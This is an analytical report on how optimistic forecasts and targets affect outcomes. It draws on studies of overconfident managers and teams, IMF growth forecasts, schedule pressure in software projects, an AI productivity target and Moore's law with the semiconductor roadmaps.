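Optimism can also improve some companies' results by leading them to take larger risks. In Hilary's example, an optimistic manager builds a bigger factory to use a new technology and earns more if the technology works. Suppose it has a 50% chance of working. A small factory costs $100 million and brings in $250 million if the technology works, while a large one costs $200 million and brings in $400 million. If the technology fails, both bring in nothing. The small factory makes $150 million or loses $100 million, for an average gain of $25 million. The large one makes or loses $200 million, so its average gain is zero. Anyone who studied only the companies whose technology worked would conclude that the large factory was the better decision.

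### How one person's overconfidence can help a team

Simon Gervais and Itay Goldstein (2007), in *The Positive Effects of Biased Self-Perceptions in Firms*, modelled a firm in which each person's effort is worth more when others work hard. A programmer's extra work, for instance, may bring in little money unless someone else sells the product. Someone who overestimates their own productivity works harder, so their colleagues gain more from working hard too. Everyone, including the overconfident person, can end up better off.

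Adding a second person to the earlier effort model shows how this works. Both people have a true ability of 0.1, and each receives 1 if their joint project succeeds. The chance of success is 0.1 × e₁ + 0.1 × e₂ + 0.5 × e₁ × e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their efforts. The last term makes one person's effort more valuable when the other works harder. As before, each person's effort reduces their payoff by half the square of that effort.

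Each person correctly predicts how hard the other will work. The first person therefore chooses effort equal to the ability they believe they have plus half of the colleague's effort. The colleague, who has an accurate belief, chooses 0.1 plus half of the first person's effort.

| First person's believed ability | First person's effort | Colleague's effort | Actual chance of success | First person's payoff | Colleague's payoff |
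|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (accurate) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 13% | 0.050 | 0.085 |
| 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 22% | 0.040 | 0.140 |
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.010 | 0.205 |

When the first person believes their ability is 0.25, the chance of success more than doubles and both people gain. The first person works too hard for their true ability, but the colleague's extra effort more than makes up for that. If the first person believes their ability is 0.40, they are no better off than with an accurate belief, and above that they are worse off. The colleague keeps gaining, and so do the firm's owners, provided they keep part of the value of a success and don't have to pay extra for the effort.

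The overconfident person benefits only if the two people's efforts reinforce each other. Without the last term in the formula, the colleague would work no harder, and the overconfident person would bear the burden of the extra effort and get nothing back from the colleague. The colleague and the owners would still gain from the higher chance of success.

Gervais and Goldstein found that everyone can benefit even when the firm sets pay to maximise its own value. But a firm can also take advantage of overconfident staff. Hilary told INSEAD Knowledge that a company could offer pay for reaching ambitious targets, and that overconfident employees would work very hard for the money, miss the targets and not get paid.

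The result is different when colleagues see how hard a leader works before choosing their own effort. In the example, an accurate leader would already work harder to encourage the colleague, choosing an effort of 0.4 and getting the highest payoff they can, 0.050. Overconfidence would push the leader's effort above 0.4 and reduce their payoff. Gervais and Goldstein similarly concluded that a leader's overconfidence can't make everyone better off, though colleagues and owners may still gain at the leader's expense.

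In the team experiment by Bruhin and colleagues, overconfident people worked harder and their teams earned more, which fits the model fairly well. But in the model, everyone has a single worthwhile project. In a real firm, an overconfident person may persuade colleagues to work hard on the wrong project.

### Growth forecasts and later recessions

Research on national economies better separates the effect of optimism from that of good news. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) studied the growth forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes for all its members. In a survey they cite, 75% of national authorities agreed that the forecasts were valuable inputs to economic policy. From 1990 to 2016, the IMF's forecasts of the next year's growth were 0.58 percentage points too high on average.

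A recession makes the forecast before it look optimistic, so simply checking whether recessions followed optimistic forecasts would be misleading. Suppose the IMF forecasts growth of 3%, but a drought shrinks the economy by 1%. The forecast is four points too high and a recession follows it, but the drought causes both the error and the recession.

Beaudry and Willems therefore looked for optimism that came from the forecaster rather than the economy. At the IMF, a mission chief leads the team for each country and strongly influences its forecast. The IMF regularly moves mission chiefs between countries, and some are consistently more optimistic than others. The researchers identified 705 mission chiefs, 475 of whom had led teams for more than one country.

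For example, if a mission chief had worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, the researchers measured how optimistic the chief's forecasts for Albania and Thailand were, after allowing for the usual errors in each country and year. They used this to predict how over-optimistic the forecasts for Rwanda would be, then checked whether recessions were more common where predicted optimism was higher. Because the measure leaves out Rwanda's own record, a drought there would not make the mission chief look more optimistic.

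Mission chiefs whose forecasts for other countries were one percentage point more optimistic made forecasts only about 0.1 points more optimistic for the country left out. The researchers therefore added a second measure of optimism, the error in the team's first-year forecast, reasoning that a team too optimistic about the first year will probably be too optimistic about the next two.

With both measures, overestimating average growth in the second and third years by one percentage point raised the chance of a recession in the third year by about 8 percentage points. Countries were in recession 25.2% of the time, so the risk rose by nearly a third. With controls for debt, inflation and trading conditions, the researchers' figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 points.

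The second measure is easier to doubt than the first. Trouble at a country's banks could lower growth in the first year, making that year's forecast look optimistic, and then cause a recession in the third. Beaudry and Willems ran a standard test of whether the two measures were compatible. Across all countries, they passed with the controls included but failed at the usual 5% level without them. Using mission chiefs alone gave a larger estimated effect of 14 to 17 points, though with more uncertainty.

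The researchers also used a simpler method, comparing three-year forecast errors with recessions in the following year without using mission chiefs. The estimated effect was much smaller: an error of one percentage point was associated with a recession risk only about 1.6 percentage points higher. The evidence that over-optimism does harm is stronger than the evidence about how much harm it does.

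The method also assumes that mission chiefs affect an economy only through their forecasts. But mission chiefs talk to governments, and an optimistic chief might encourage a government to spend more freely. Beaudry and Willems found no significant effect in advanced economies, which have many other sources of forecasts. This supports their view that the forecasts matter, but an IMF official's advice probably also has less influence there.

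The American Economic Association's *The downside of great expectations* (2022) summarises the journal version of the study. Overestimating average annual growth by one percentage point reduced growth three years later by about one point. In the 2018 version, over-optimism also made income per person more likely to be lower than it had been four years earlier. For some countries, then, growth before the recession did not make up for the loss.

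### Borrowing against expected growth

When the IMF forecast faster growth, economies grew faster for about two years and more slowly from the fourth year onwards. Beaudry and Willems found this pattern using all changes in forecasts, justified or not, so some of the early growth may have come from real improvements that the IMF correctly foresaw.

Studies of false announcements give better evidence of a short-run boost. Beaudry and Willems describe research, beginning with Oh and Waldman (1990), on official figures that made the American economy look stronger than it was. Economic activity tended to rise after such figures came out, although statisticians later revised them down.

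The later slowdown seems to come from borrowing. After a more optimistic forecast, private borrowing grew quickly, and public debt grew faster from the second year. Investment fell as a share of national income, which suggests that people spent much of the extra money on consumption. A country that borrows to build a port still has the port if growth disappoints, so borrowing might do less harm when it pays for something productive, as some borrowing for AI data centres does.

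Willems compared a favorable growth forecast to telling someone they will win the lottery in five years. Anyone who believed it would want to spend some of the winnings early. The American Economic Association gives the example of Portugal in the early 2000s, where the government and private sector borrowed heavily because they expected closer ties with the rest of Europe to bring growth. They were still in debt when the global financial crisis arrived.

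The government borrowing that results from an optimistic growth forecast seems too small to raise the risk of recession by 8 points unless companies and households also borrow. Suppose national income starts at 100, the government expects growth of 3% a year, and the economy grows by 2%. If the government spends a fifth of the income it expected and collects a fifth of actual income in tax, it has to borrow 0.2 in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, for a total of about 1.2% of the country's starting income.

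But private borrowing responded much less to forecasts in emerging and developing countries, where the effect on recessions appeared. The borrowing results also come from all changes in forecasts, not just the optimism of mission chiefs. Borrowing is a plausible explanation for the later recessions, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect on recessions.

### Short-run gains and later losses

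Hilary and colleagues looked for better company results over the following year, while the economic slowdown appeared only after three or four years. A company that gained from optimism for a year and lost from it in the fourth would look like a success in their study. Their results therefore don't rule out a later loss, and the slowdown in countries is a reason to look for one.

Whether a company is worse off later probably depends on how its people act on the forecast. If executives only work longer hours, they may end up tired, but the company owes no extra money when it misses its forecast. If the company also hires staff, signs long leases and borrows, it has to keep paying for them from less income than it expected. The combined evidence fits a brief gain followed by a larger loss, although the evidence for the gain is mostly correlational, while the evidence for the loss comes from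 a study that did more to isolate the effect of optimism.

Budgeting for a worse result than expected can limit the damage. In later research with Ramzy Al-Amine, Willems found that overly cautious growth forecasts seemed to have a small positive effect, much smaller than the harm from over-optimism. Beaudry and Willems cite the economist Jeffrey Frankel on Chile, which based its budgets in the late 2000s on a conservative estimate of the price of copper, one of its main exports. When the global financial crisis came, the government could afford to support the economy.

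## Schedules and targets in software projects

Software teams often record how long a project took, how many hours they spent on it and how many defects testers found. Researchers can use those records to check whether a team that finished early also did worse work, which is hard to tell from company profits or national growth. Writing software is also a large part of developing AI.

Most of these studies are about targets rather than forecasts. If a team estimates that a project will take 18 months and a client tells it to finish in 12, researchers usually call the six-month gap schedule pressure. An optimistic forecast creates this pressure when someone turns it into a deadline.

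### How an optimistic estimate becomes a tight deadline

Companies often set tight deadlines by accident. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and concluded that errors in cost estimation usually cause time pressure. For example, a company that promises a customer a date based on too low an estimate puts its engineers under pressure.

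The planning fallacy explains some of these errors, but a schedule can be too short even when more of its estimates are too high than too low. On one IT project, staff overestimated the hours for 215 of 443 tasks and underestimated them for 196. The project still took 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15%. A task expected to take 30 hours can finish at most 30 hours under its estimate, but it can run over by hundreds. A few large overruns can therefore outweigh many small savings.

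A client's hopes might also lower an estimate. In laboratory studies, irrelevant and misleading information strongly affected software estimates. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) reviews a randomised field experiment in which Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Misleading information affected these companies' estimates much less than the laboratory studies had suggested. If engineers at an AI company respond similarly, a chief executive's optimistic date may barely affect their own estimates of when they will finish, but it could still change their work if it becomes their deadline.

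### Time, hours and defects under pressure

*The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) analysed projects from 1984 to 1994 at an IT company with annual revenue of $1 billion. It measured pressure as the percentage by which management cut the team's time estimate, so cutting 100 days to 80 counts as 20%. It adjusted for differences in software complexity and the maturity of the company's working methods, and measured time and hours relative to product size.

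Projects took longest when the pressure was very low or very high. On a curve fitted to the data, projects finished fastest when managers cut the estimate by 55%, and used the fewest hours when they cut it by 74%. Pressure had no significant effect on the number of defects testers found in a given amount of code.

The benefit of cuts that deep is hard to believe. The curve is a parabola with its lowest point at a 55% cut, and it rises equally on both sides. A 100% cut is 45 points from the lowest point and no cut is 55 points from it, so the curve predicts that a team given no time would finish sooner than a team working to its own estimate. Managers may also have cut deepest where they knew the estimates were padded, in which case those projects would have beaten their estimates anyway. The sample was also small, so a real increase in defects would be easy to miss.

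In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, two of the same researchers, Nan and Harter (2009), used better data from a $25 billion-a-year technology company that tried to keep bias out of its estimates. They studied budget cuts and schedule cuts separately. Moderate budget cuts reduced both the time and the work that projects needed, while large cuts increased them. They found no such pattern for schedule cuts.

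The Norwegian column *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?* ("What happens when the budget or delivery date is squeezed?") reports that the study covered 66 projects. Budget cuts of up to about 10% of the team's estimate helped, cuts between 10% and 25% brought no further gain, and larger cuts made the team less productive.

Nan and Harter suggest that problems between clients and developers offset any gains from mild schedule pressure. Good project management, including extra staff, may have prevented harm from severe pressure. With only 66 projects, the study could also have missed a modest effect. The result still matters for AI forecasts, which usually give a date, because the study found a clear effect for budget pressure but not for schedule pressure.

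Nan and Harter (2009) held quality constant when they compared time and effort, so their results provide little evidence about defects. *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2001) provides more direct evidence. In one of its experiments, the researchers set an estimate 40% below what the programmers' earlier work suggested, and the programmers made more errors. Because the researchers chose the estimate themselves, a manager's decision to cut padded estimates can't explain the result.

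In the review by Kuutila and colleagues, most high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. The 2003 experiment also found faster work but, unusually, no loss of quality.

The same review describes a disagreement between studies that measure productivity and models that companies use to plan projects. In most planning models, a shorter schedule increases the total hours of work. Both could be right if they cover different periods. A programming experiment may end when the participants hand in their code, while a project's total hours include the time spent repairing the code later.

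### How a deadline saves time and how it wastes time

A tight deadline can save time because people often use whatever time they have. A team with two spare weeks may start slowly, polish features that nobody asked for, or hold longer meetings. If a manager removes those two weeks, the team can deliver the same product sooner.

Some of the work that fills spare time is useful. One company paid its project leaders a bonus for accurately predicting how long their projects would take. The next year, their predictions were far more accurate, but productivity fell. The leaders had raised their predictions until they were almost certain to meet them, and their teams used the extra time for testing, training, documentation and other improvements. Tighter estimates would have made the projects faster, but partly by removing work that might have prevented later problems.

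Once a team has removed idle time and extras, it can only go faster by cutting work that the product needs. Testing is easy to cut because the software looks the same on launch day whether or not it was thoroughly tested. The faults that testing would have caught remain, and they take longer to fix later because programmers may have written more code that depends on the faulty parts.

Suppose a team estimates that a project will take 100 days: 60 days of programming, 30 of testing and 10 of idle time and extras. If a manager shortens the schedule, the first ten days come from the idle time and extras, which does no damage. Any further cuts come from testing. The team drops its least useful tests first, so the damage starts small and grows quickly. If the team skips s days of testing, it later needs s²/10 days for repairs, so skipping more than ten days of testing adds more time than it saves.

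| Days cut from the schedule | Day of release | Days of testing skipped | Days of repairs after release | Day on which the software works properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 15 | 85 | 5 | 2.5 | 87.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 25 | 75 | 15 | 22.5 | 97.5 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 | 40 | 110 |

The best cut is 15 days. Between 15 and 26 days, the team still finishes earlier than it would have without pressure, but each extra day cut reduces the gain. Beyond about 26 days, the team has working software later than it would have on the original schedule. A company that recorded only release dates would see an improvement in every row and might conclude that it should cut even more.

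These numbers are invented, and the best cut would differ in other kinds of work. If a fault can cause serious harm before anyone repairs it, skipping even five days of testing could be too much. A team that doesn't know how many faults it has missed can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

*Impact of schedule estimation on software project behavior* (Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, 1985) examines how a project's schedule changes the project itself. Abdel-Hamid and his colleagues used a computer simulation of software development. According to Nan and colleagues, schedule pressure in the simulation affects programmers' error rates and productivity, as well as their managers' decisions. Changes in pressure had large effects on how much time and work a simulated project needed. A simulation can track these effects through a whole project, but their size depends on its designers' assumptions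 about programmers and managers.

In 1999, Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Swett published an experiment on how goals affect the management of software projects. They argued that a project's initial plan isn't necessarily the best one to keep following. An early forecast can become the plan before anyone knows much about the work, and managers may then cut tests or features that matter more than meeting its date.

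Managers can also respond to a tight deadline by hiring, but the new staff may come too late to help. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) used the simulation to examine how quickly staff leave, how quickly the company replaces them and how long new people take to become useful. It found that these factors can make a project longer and more expensive.

Suppose five engineers have 30 days of work left, and the company adds two more. The newcomers need ten days to learn the code, and during that time each takes up half of an experienced engineer's day. The team works at the pace of four engineers for ten days and seven after that, so it finishes in about 26 days instead of 30. If the company had waited until ten days of work remained, adding the same two people would have delayed the project by more than a day.

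Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks called the law an outrageous simplification, and *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?* reports that the 66 projects in Nan and Harter's study didn't support it. Extra staff can evidently help if they arrive early enough.

There may still be a limit to how much time extra staff can save. According to a 2019 post in Communications of the ACM, adding staff can shorten a software project by at most 25% from its best schedule. If the best schedule is 18 months, the project would still take at least 13.5 months, even if the client wanted it in 12. This suggests that an optimistic forecast can attract more money than an ordinary team can use to finish sooner. The rule concerns human programmers, so it may not hold where AI systems do much of the programming.

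### Deadlines that few people can meet

Managers sometimes add spare time to a deadline so that developers won't skip tests. Robert Austin examined this practice in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), using a mathematical model of developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. In his model, adding time doesn't always protect quality.

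In Austin's model, the best policy is to set deadlines that few developers can regularly meet. When deadlines are generous, most developers finish on time and anyone who doesn't will stand out, so a developer whose task turns out to be unusually hard has a strong reason to take a shortcut. Missing a deadline is less embarrassing if it is so short that most people miss it. Nan and colleagues explain Austin's result by saying that developers then feel less obliged to meet the date and are more willing to spend time on quality.

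On this reasoning, a wildly optimistic date could do less damage than a slightly optimistic one, because nobody would take shortcuts to meet it. It would also do less to speed up the work. But Austin's result depends on developers being able to miss a deadline without much punishment when their colleagues miss it too. If a chief executive has promised the date to investors, the whole company may suffer when everyone is late, and managers may push for shortcuts even though no individual is to blame.

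### A target to double output with AI

Many companies now set targets for how much their engineers should produce with AI. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), these targets rely on the large gains that industry leaders promise in public. Forecasts by AI developers can therefore become targets at companies that use AI but don't develop it.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

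The target was far more ambitious than the evidence supported. In controlled experiments, AI tools had made people 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, but in the largest field study of experienced open-source developers, AI had made them 19% slower. The company still reached the target in the tenth month, two months before the deadline.

To find out why, the researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools. They estimated what would have changed anyway from the output of developers who never used the tools.

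Output barely changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience, reaching twice the original level after roughly nine months of use. With stricter controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the estimated gain was about 50% rather than 100%. The added pull requests were larger than before and included a higher proportion of new features and bug fixes, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces.

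Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. Even if the target caused all of those extra days, they contributed far less than the tools and the skill of using them. Developers may also have worked harder each day, which a count of working days would not measure.

The target could have had a larger effect by persuading people to try AI. He and colleagues write that it led most developers to start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But the company introduced Claude Code at around the same time, and developers might have adopted it without a target. Anthropic then released two much stronger models, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose most steeply after Opus 4.5 and eventually reached about 90%.

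Everyone at the company received the target on the same day, so He and colleagues had no comparison group without one and don't estimate the target's own effect. The company also put no limit on how much its developers could use the tools, and the researchers regard the gain as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

The researchers measured the quality of finished code by the share of merged changes that developers later reversed and the share they had to fix. Both stayed flat, but at a constant rate the total number of faults still rises with output. If 2% of changes are faulty, a company that goes from merging 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 will add 40 faulty ones a month instead of 20.

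Reviewers found it harder to keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were. In the worked example, skipped tests led to repairs after the release. Superficial reviews could similarly cause problems later, but the study ended in the same month that output reached the target, which left little time for such problems to appear.

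AI developers' own projects show a less consistent fall in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share hardly changed after AI tools arrived. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the share was typically about 8 points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people caused it. Contributors whom the researchers call fleet operators had fewer than 30% of their pull requests reviewed, but their share was only about half in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use.

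More code also doesn't bring an equal increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Some of the extra code may have improved the products, but testing, review and decisions about what to build probably held back many releases. For the same reason, the share of code that AI writes at Anthropic is a poor guide to how much faster the company's models improve.

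Neither study separates the effect of a target from the effect of the AI tools. A company could separate them by giving every team the same tools and randomly choosing half the teams to receive a target. It would need to keep counting faults for months after the deadline, since the teams with a target might finish first and then spend longer on repairs.

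## Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmaps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, forecast how fast chips would improve. No single company can set deadlines for all the firms whose work goes into a new kind of chip, but by the 1990s the industry was using a version of his forecast, known as Moore's law, as a shared timetable. Moore's law is the most commonly cited example of a self-fulfilling technology forecast.

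### What Moore forecast

Moore's forecast was about the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component in a given year. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely, so beyond some point the cost per component rises. Moore observed that the lowest-cost number had roughly doubled every year, and he forecast that it would keep doubling at that rate for at least ten years and reach 65,000 in 1975.

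Moore based his forecast on a graph with only a handful of points, but the forecast held. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) recounts that when Moore returned to the subject in 1975, a memory chip with almost 65,000 components was about to go on sale. Moore now expected slower growth, with the number of components per chip doubling about every two years.

Kyu explains Moore's reasoning in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. Chips had become about 65,000 times more complex than the first ones, which held a single transistor. Larger chips and finer lines had contributed a factor of about 640, and cleverer design a factor of about 100. Moore thought clever design could contribute only another factor of four, so most further gains in complexity would have to come from larger chips and finer lines.

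Moore also expected a new type of memory chip to keep growth fast for a few more years. That chip was too sensitive to natural radiation, so the slowdown came almost at once. Chips then improved at about the rate he had forecast, but they had fewer components than he predicted.

Other versions of the law followed. Schaller gives the doubling time after 1975 as 18 months, and the American industry's 1994 plan was based on a fourfold increase every three years, which is the same rate. Over ten years, the number of components grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

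### Why a shared date lowers the risk

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns need new machines, coatings, masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and inspection instruments. Design firms also need software that can handle the extra components on each chip. None of these is much use until the others are ready.

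Suppose six suppliers each make an essential part of a new chip generation, and each can prepare for a launch in either two years or three. If all six prepare for the early date, each makes $60 million. If any supplier prepares for the later date, the launch happens in three years. A supplier that planned for three years then makes $40 million, while one that was ready a year early makes $10 million, because it paid for idle machines and staff.

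Let p be the chance that the other five all choose the early date. A supplier that also chooses it expects 60p + 10(1 − p) million dollars, compared with a certain $40 million from the later date, so the early date is better only if p is above 60%. If the supplier thinks each of the others is 80% likely to choose the early date, independently of the rest, p is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and it plans for three years. If a published date raises its confidence in each of them to 95%, p rises to 77% and it plans for two years. The launch then comes a year earlier, even though nobody works harder and the technology is the same.

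Confidence matters more as the number of firms grows. With one other supplier, a 60% chance that it will be early is just enough, but with 20 others, each would have to be about 97.5% likely to be early.

A shared forecast could also slow an industry down. If every company plans for a technology to arrive in three years, a supplier that could be ready in two has no reason to hurry. If the date turns out to be impossible, every company that prepared for it loses money while it waits.

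### How the roadmaps worked

American chipmakers began to plan together because they were falling behind Japanese rivals. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how the US Defense Department paid half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers with a budget of $200 million a year. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to cut the time between its members' new generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two.

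Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the workshops that produced the plans. In April 1991, nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government considered how to make a memory chip with features 120 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. The industry generally accepted that it could go faster but questioned whether this would be worth the money.

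Moore chaired a larger workshop in Texas in November 1992, where about 200 specialists planned five generations over 15 years. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, with 35% for lithography and 25% for etching and laying down metal wiring. Updated plans followed in 1994 and 1997 under the name National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined, and from 1999 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors had a full new edition every two years. The last one, dated 2015, appeared in 2016.

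Each edition contained tables of the specifications the industry would need to meet in each future year, such as the area of a memory cell or the thickness of an insulating layer. According to Kyu, a white box in these tables meant that manufacturers already had a solution, a yellow box meant that they knew of one, and a red box meant that nobody knew of one. Engineers called a row of red boxes the "redbrick wall", and researchers could see from it where a breakthrough was needed and how long they had to find it.

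In the roadmaps, companies were expected to pay for work on the nearest two generations themselves. Universities and government laboratories would lead research on the most distant generation, where many problems had no known solution. But the roadmaps assigned no money and made nobody responsible for meeting a date. Most of the entries were closer to forecasts, though they were often called targets.

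### Three accounts of the law's influence

Moore came to think that his law almost drove the industry. In a 1996 remark that Schaller quotes, he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained that companies knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly than it predicted. Flamm similarly writes that, before the roadmaps, firms planned around Moore's law because they expected their competitors to keep to it, even if a slower schedule might have been more profitable.

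Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues from company history that Moore designed the law to push his own engineers, sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and beat other firms. Intel could not keep to the law unless other companies developed the right materials and machines, so Moore and his associates promoted it throughout the industry. They also set up the roadmaps, which helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

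If Lécuyer is right, Moore's law was partly a target, set by people with the money and influence to help meet it. A toolmaker may have prepared for Intel's date because Intel was a large customer. If so, it would have done the same if Intel had sent it a schedule privately. The public forecast mattered more for firms that did not deal with Intel and had no other way to know its plans.

Ethan Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law appears to have held for decades partly because people kept changing what it said. Moore's 1975 graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and none from those years qualified. When his colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977, he left out this qualification, and readers saw unbroken growth. Mollick's own data on 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s show density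 doubling about every 26 months, slower than any of the usual versions of the law.

Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his forecast in 1975. This is hard to reconcile with Lécuyer's claim that Moore designed the law as a tool, unless the law was mostly promoted later. Moore was recalling events from 30 years earlier and may have been modest about his influence.

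Mollick attributes the pace around 1980 more to competition from Japan than to Moore's law. American firms were late with a new generation of memory chips because they were trying out techniques meant for the next one. In earlier years, this would probably have delayed the whole generation. But Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs, reached the market almost two years ahead of most American firms and took most of the sales. After that, firms had a reason to keep pace regardless of Moore's law, because a company that fell behind could expect to lose its customers. Mollick accepts that the law later influenced firms' plans, so his argument counts mainly against the idea that a single forecast from 1965 guided the industry all along.

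### Whether the roadmaps set the pace

The industry sped up in the years after SEMATECH adopted its two-year goal, so those years offer a test. The table compares the 1994 roadmap's forecasts for memory chips with the dates Kyu gives for processors of about the same feature size.

| Feature size in the 1994 roadmap | Year forecast | Processor date |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1998 | January 1998 |
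| 180 nm | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | May 2004 (90 nm) |
| 70 nm | 2010 | January 2006 (65 nm) |

From 1998 to 2006, a new generation of processors arrived every two years on average, and by 2006 the industry was about four years ahead of the roadmap. Flamm dates the start of this faster pace slightly earlier, because he says the 250 nm generation arrived a year before the date in the 1994 roadmap.

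But the 1994 roadmap had forecast three-year intervals. The roadmaps didn't adopt the two-year cycle until 1997, and by Flamm's dating, firms had already sped up by then. The published forecasts therefore can't have started the speedup. SEMATECH's two-year goal could have, and so could the shared work of finding problems that would delay a new generation. Flamm credits this joint planning, which might have helped even if the roadmaps had contained no dates beyond the next generation.

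Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the United States on the international roadmap committee, gave a different explanation, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004). When an economist asked him why the roadmap had underestimated the pace, he said the industry had adopted the two-year cycle for purely competitive reasons. He added that the roadmap might have helped by giving firms a date to beat, in which case an overly cautious forecast sped up the work.

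Later roadmaps kept the two-year cycle for the near future but forecast a return to three years after that. Many people in the industry wanted the slower pace because it would have been more profitable, but Flamm reports that, as of 2009, firms had mostly not heeded calls to slow down. A firm that slowed down alone would lose sales to its rivals, and it would gain no advantage over them if they all slowed down together. If publishing a date were enough to coordinate the industry, the forecasts of slower progress should have slowed it, so competition seems to have mattered more than the published dates.

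Prices also fell faster in the late 1990s. Adjusted for quality, the price of the most common type of memory chip fell by about 8% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 53% a year from 1995 to 1999. For microprocessors, the rate rose from 40% to 62%. Flamm estimates that about half of the fall in microprocessor prices came from cheaper manufacturing, and that a sixth to a third of that half came from the shift from a three-year cycle to a two-year one. The faster cycle therefore explains about 8% to 17% of the total fall, not counting any extra speed or quality that came with smaller features.

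Even that may give the roadmaps too much credit. Power transistors gain much less from finer lines, yet their price, which had been falling by less than 1% a year, began falling by about 10% a year, so something else, such as weak demand or stronger competition, was probably pushing down prices across the industry. Flamm was also one of the officials who devised the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, though he calls the effect of the faster cycle on microprocessors significant rather than predominant.

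Moore's law was not clearly an optimistic forecast. Moore extended a trend he had measured, and the 1994 roadmap predicted that feature sizes would shrink more slowly than they did. The case is better evidence about the effect of a credible shared date than about the effect of an exaggerated one.

### Milestones the industry missed

The roadmaps were too optimistic about some other quantities. The 1994 edition expected the capacity of memory chips to quadruple every three years, but according to Kyu it doubled every two years. From 1995 to 2010, capacity would have grown by a factor of 1,024 at the expected rate, compared with about 181 at the rate Kyu gives.

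Features could shrink faster than planned while capacity grew more slowly, because capacity also depends on the chip's size and design. In the 1992 plan, each generation's smaller features would fit about 1.9 times as many components into the same area, and each memory chip would be about 1.5 times as large. Together these would increase capacity about 2.9 times, so quadrupling it would require a further factor of 1.4 from better design. Moore had already warned in 1975 that gains from clever design were running out.

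A shared date can do harm, as it did when toolmakers prepared for larger wafers. They followed the roadmap's timing in developing equipment for wafers 300 millimetres across, up from 200. Chipmakers adopted the new size later than expected, partly because of a downturn, and the toolmakers bore the cost of being early. In the example of the six suppliers, the toolmakers are the ones left with $10 million. At the symposium reported by the National Research Council, the economist David Mowery said the roadmap was not at fault, since no plan can remove uncertainty. He also warned that agreement on one path may push out less orthodox ideas.

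The forecasts for memory cells show how the roadmaps' authors responded to success. Kyu lists the cell area that successive editions predicted, here in square nanometres:

| Edition | Predicted for 2013 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,100 | – |
| 2003 | 6,100 | 2,500 |
| 2005 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2007 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2009 | 3,840 | 1,300 |
| 2011 | 3,140 | 1,300 |
| 2013 | 4,700 | 1,600 |

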